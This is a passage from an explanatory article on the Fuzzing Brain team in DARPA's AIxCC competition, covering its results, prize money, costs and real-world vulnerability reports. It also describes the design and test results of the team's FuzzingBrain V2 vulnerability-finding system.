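Huang and two of his teammates, Ze Sheng and Qingxiao Xu, co-wrote this study with members of Team Atlanta and staff of Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped run the competition. They all had a stake in how it explained the results, and a conclusion that favours sturdy engineering makes the winners look good. However, the scores come from the official database, and at least two security experts checked the classification of patches. Zhang and colleagues presented the study at USENIX Security, a leading academic conference, in August 2026. It was a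 runner-up for the distinguished paper award, according to Georgia Tech (2026).

### What the seven systems found together

The seven systems found 54 of the 63 seeded vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43, which is 68% of the total and about 80% of those found. DARPA first announced a total of 70 and later corrected it to 63, but in the corrected release it still mistakenly describes the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities found.

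Both shares were well above the semifinal's 37% and 25%, and the average time to produce a patch fell from two hours to 45 minutes. The improvement came partly from a year's work on the systems and partly from the newer language models, far greater computing power and longer deadlines available in the final.

A patch could pass the competition's checks without being a good repair. Zhang and colleagues reviewed patches from their two test agents by hand and found that 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the other agent's were wrong despite passing every automatic check. Some stopped an endless loop by adding an arbitrary limit without fixing the underlying mistake, while others removed the crash but changed what the program did.

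DARPA reported 18 zero-days, six in C and 12 in Java, with patches for 11. It noted that a project's maintainers had found and fixed one of the C flaws at about the same time. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, ten in C and 15 in Java, with patches for 12. Neither source explains the difference, though DARPA published its total on the day of the results, before reporting of the flaws to maintainers was complete.

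Only one of the 25 flaws was in the final's three medical projects. It was in the tool for harmonising health-care data and could make the program run out of stack memory.

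## What money did the team receive, and what became of its system?

The Fuzzing Brain team received $2 million for reaching the final, where it finished fourth and won no further prize money. The team has since published its system, rebuilt the part that finds vulnerabilities and reported more than 100 flaws in real software.

### The prizes

DARPA put the total prize money at $29.5 million. The seven finalists received $2 million each after the semifinal, and the top three in the final received $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million. The remaining $7 million was for a separate small-business track, in which lkmidas reports that 42-b3yond-6ug won a prize. Huang's team doesn't appear to have won anything in that track, since its FuzzingBrain website doesn't list such an award among its achievements and nearly all its members worked at universities.

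How the team spent its $2 million is not public.

ARPA-H committed $20 million to AIxCC, which it describes as partly for the competition's prizes and partly for getting the finalists' technology into use. This sum overlaps with the $29.5 million by an unknown amount, so adding them would count some money twice.

### What the final cost to run

For the scored final, each team also had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. These were credits for running the system, not income. Zhang and colleagues report what each team spent, and the last column below shows its final score divided by that amount.

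| Team | Cloud | Models | Total | Points per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $73,900 | $29,400 | $103,300 | 3.8 |
| Fuzzing Brain | $63,200 | $12,200 | $75,400 | 2.0 |
| Shellphish | $54,900 | $2,900 | $57,800 | 2.4 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $38,700 | $1,100 | $39,800 | 2.6 |
| Trail of Bits | $18,500 | $21,100 | $39,600 | 5.5 |
| Theori | $20,300 | $11,500 | $31,800 | 6.6 |
| Lacrosse | $7,100 | $600 | $7,800 | 1.2 |

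The Fuzzing Brain team accounted for about a fifth of all spending and an eighth of all points. It spent most of its money on roughly 100 virtual machines, which may have kept incurring charges after the system stopped submitting. Comparing spending with points is a little unfair, because teams earned no points for spending less and received their credits for free.

The team spent $12,200 on models, a quarter of its model budget. After running out of OpenAI credits in a rehearsal, it had strictly limited how long its workers could use models, and it may have overcorrected. The shutdown after the fourth day would also have reduced spending. The team spent $7,500 on Anthropic's models, $3,100 on OpenAI's and $1,600 on Google's. It counted more than 100,000 model requests in the final, so the average request cost 12 cents at most.

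DARPA advertised a much lower cost, about $152 per task, and compared it with bug bounties that can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines the figure as the cost of one successful PoV, patch, SARIF verdict or bundle. The Fuzzing Brain team had 28 PoVs, 14 patches, seven verdicts and eight bundles that counted, so by that definition it paid about $1,300 per success. The seven teams together spent $359,000, so an average of $152 implies more than 2,300 successes, but they had only 99 correct patches and 91 correct bundles. DARPA's figure presumably includes many duplicates that earned no points.

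DARPA (2025) announced in March 2025 that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each donated $350,000 in credits, or $50,000 per team, to support development for the final. That makes $150,000 per team, three times the $50,000 model budget for the scored round, most likely because the donations also covered months of development and rehearsal. Sabin (2025), in *New competition spawns a lifeline for critical infrastructure security*, reported more than $1 million from each of four companies. That figure is probably the combined total, since the three donations DARPA announced add up to $1.05 million.

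### The extra $1.4 million

When DARPA and ARPA-H announced the results, they added $1.4 million for finalists that used their systems on important real-world software. Each team could earn up to $200,000. Sabin reported that the agencies would pay in stages, as teams showed that critical infrastructure organisations were using their systems.

In practice, the agencies seem to have paid mainly for flaws found and fixed. According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, DARPA reviewed the teams' proposals, followed their dealings with project maintainers and set a limit of $10,000 per project. By the time the scheme ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000. That averages exactly $10,000 per vulnerability, so the limit may have applied to each flaw, or several teams may have been paid for the same project.

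Nobody has published how the teams divided the $830,000, but the Fuzzing Brain team probably received some of it. In *FuzzingBrain V2*, the team explains that it did not ask developers for CVE numbers, the standard public identifiers for vulnerabilities, because it reported its work with open-source projects directly to DARPA for verification. That work was under way in early 2026, before the scheme closed. If the team qualified, its total winnings would be between $2 million and $2.2 million.

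### The published code and the leaderboard

DARPA scheduled the release of the team's system for 10 August 2025, two days after the results. Sheng and colleagues published the version that ran in the final, the semifinal system and a smaller version that runs on a single virtual machine. Most people could use only the smaller version. Zhang and colleagues warn that the finalists' systems are hard to adopt because they were designed for large cloud clusters, while an individual developer needs something cheap that runs on one machine.

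The team also turned its comparison of language models into a public benchmark, the FuzzingBrain leaderboard, which uses about 40 AIxCC challenges and a version of the competition's scoring.

The team needed the larger set because its first 19 challenges were too easy to distinguish the best models. Those models differed more in speed. GPT-4.1 averaged about 18 minutes per challenge, while o3-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, averaged about 40 but produced no more PoVs and three fewer patches. A public benchmark like this also becomes less reliable over time, since later models may have been trained on the challenges and their solutions.

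### Flaws in real software

By February 2026 the team had reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 open-source projects, according to its FuzzingBrain website. Maintainers had confirmed 43 and fixed 36. The projects included CUPS, a printing system; ImageMagick, an image editor; and Ghidra, a tool for reverse-engineering compiled programs.

The website's figure of 36 "patches merged" counts flaws fixed in the official versions of the software. The website does not credit each fix to a person or a program, so the figure does not show how many of them FuzzingBrain wrote.

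The team then began generating harnesses for code that had few or none, whereas much of its earlier work had used existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses. This lets fuzzers test code they have hardly touched, but a bad harness produces false alarms. For example, if a harness for the temperature program supplied a list of seven readings where the real program always has eight, a request for reading 8 might crash the program, but no outsider could cause that crash in normal use.

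To avoid this, the team requires each harness to have no bugs of its own, call the library's functions in the order the library expects, reach the code by a route open to outsiders, and start from a function that an attacker would have reason to target. The team first applied these conditions to 586 existing OSS-Fuzz harnesses and proposed 53 repairs. One repaired harness exposed a 25-year-old memory error in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

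The team then spent two weeks on the libraries behind Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome. It generated 472 harnesses for 58 libraries and reported 30 vulnerabilities, 16 of which maintainers had confirmed by the team's next update. It discarded another 52 crashes after its own checks. Before reporting a crash, the team now has to reproduce it through both the harness and the library's public functions, and check it against what the maintainers regard as a security problem.

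That update on the FuzzingBrain website gives a running total of 103 vulnerabilities in 56 projects. Of these, 70 were confirmed, and 12 of the 70 had not yet been fixed. The team says its false alarm rate is below 5%, but maintainers had not yet assessed about a third of the reports. The team rated about half of the newest 41 findings as high severity and none as critical. Many are memory errors, and others let an attacker crash a program or exhaust its memory.

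### FuzzingBrain V2

In May 2026 the team described a new version of its system that finds vulnerabilities but does not patch them. *FuzzingBrain V2* lists patching as future work, even though the team had fallen furthest behind on patches in the final.

For a full scan, a language model divides the program into up to five areas by what the code does, such as reading one part of an image file. A second model goes through the functions one at a time and records *suspicious points*, which are short descriptions of possible flaws that refer to the program's logic instead of line numbers. A third model discards the points it is certain are mistaken, and a fourth tries to write an input that triggers each remaining flaw.

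Fuzzing plays a much bigger role than before. One fuzzer explores the whole program in the background, starting from inputs a model wrote. Another varies the failed inputs for a particular suspicious point while the model works on its next attempt.

V2 found 36 of the final's 40 seeded C vulnerabilities in the team's own test. That result is not comparable with Team Atlanta's 29 or the original FuzzingBrain's 14 in the competition, mainly because the team gave V2 the harness and sanitizer that would expose each flaw. In the live final, systems had to identify these themselves, sometimes from among dozens of harnesses. V2 also used Claude Opus 4.5 and other models released after the final, and its designers already knew the challenges.

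V2 also avoided the breakdowns of the live event. The 36 flaws it found include all 12 in Wireshark, a huge project on which several competing systems had broken down. Background fuzzing found 11 of those 12 within about five minutes each, so they were easy to find once the program was running with the right harness.

Although other conditions favoured V2, it had less time than the competition allowed, with at most two hours for a delta scan instead of six, and four for a full scan instead of 12. The 40 tests cost $1,786 in total.

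It is fairer to compare V2 with other tools that were also told where to look. Zhang and colleagues gave ordinary parallel fuzzing the right harnesses and up to six hours, and it found 30 of the same 40 flaws in at least one of three runs. The V2 team gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, the right harness and sanitizer and up to two hours of human guidance per challenge, and it found 26. V2 found six more flaws than parallel fuzzing, compared with 22 more than its predecessor.

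V2's advantage is mostly on hard flaws. Huang's team classed 12 of the 40 flaws as hard, and V2 found nine of them, compared with five for Team Atlanta. When Huang's team removed the tools that show the models what happened as the program ran, V2 found only one of the 12.

One of the difficult flaws resembles the mistake in the temperature program. A program looks up the seconds of a timestamp in a table with 60 entries, numbered 0 to 59. A leap second is numbered 60, so the program reads past the end of the table. Random inputs almost never get that far, because an earlier check rejects nearly every date with a 60th second. V2's traces showed that it was not reaching the lookup, so it tried historical leap seconds until one passed the check, which took 127 attempts.

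### What the team wanted next

Huang and three teammates had presented their lessons at DEF CON in August 2025. They said language models were "already super good" at finding and patching vulnerabilities, but building a reliable system around them was "actually very hard". They were surprised by how fast the models had improved. They also found that models made up more things and raised more false alarms in long conversations, which may be one reason V2 divides the work among several agents.

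The team wanted better models, both commercial and freely downloadable, and datasets for training and testing them on security work. They also wanted faster, cheaper agents that could handle logical flaws and software without harnesses. The team, which had lost so much to one missing parameter, also asked for better tools for testing and debugging systems built on language models.

The team has made the most progress on software without harnesses. It has published much less on another priority, checking patches more strictly than PoVs and functional tests can.

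A general programming agent can now do much of the searching for which the team wrote ten separate strategies in 2025. In a 2026 benchmark of 304 vulnerabilities, OpenSSF compared a standard fuzzer with Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. The fuzzer found 80 vulnerabilities, and the agent found 244, including all but six of the fuzzer's 80, at an average of about $17 per attempt. Stronger models have come out since.
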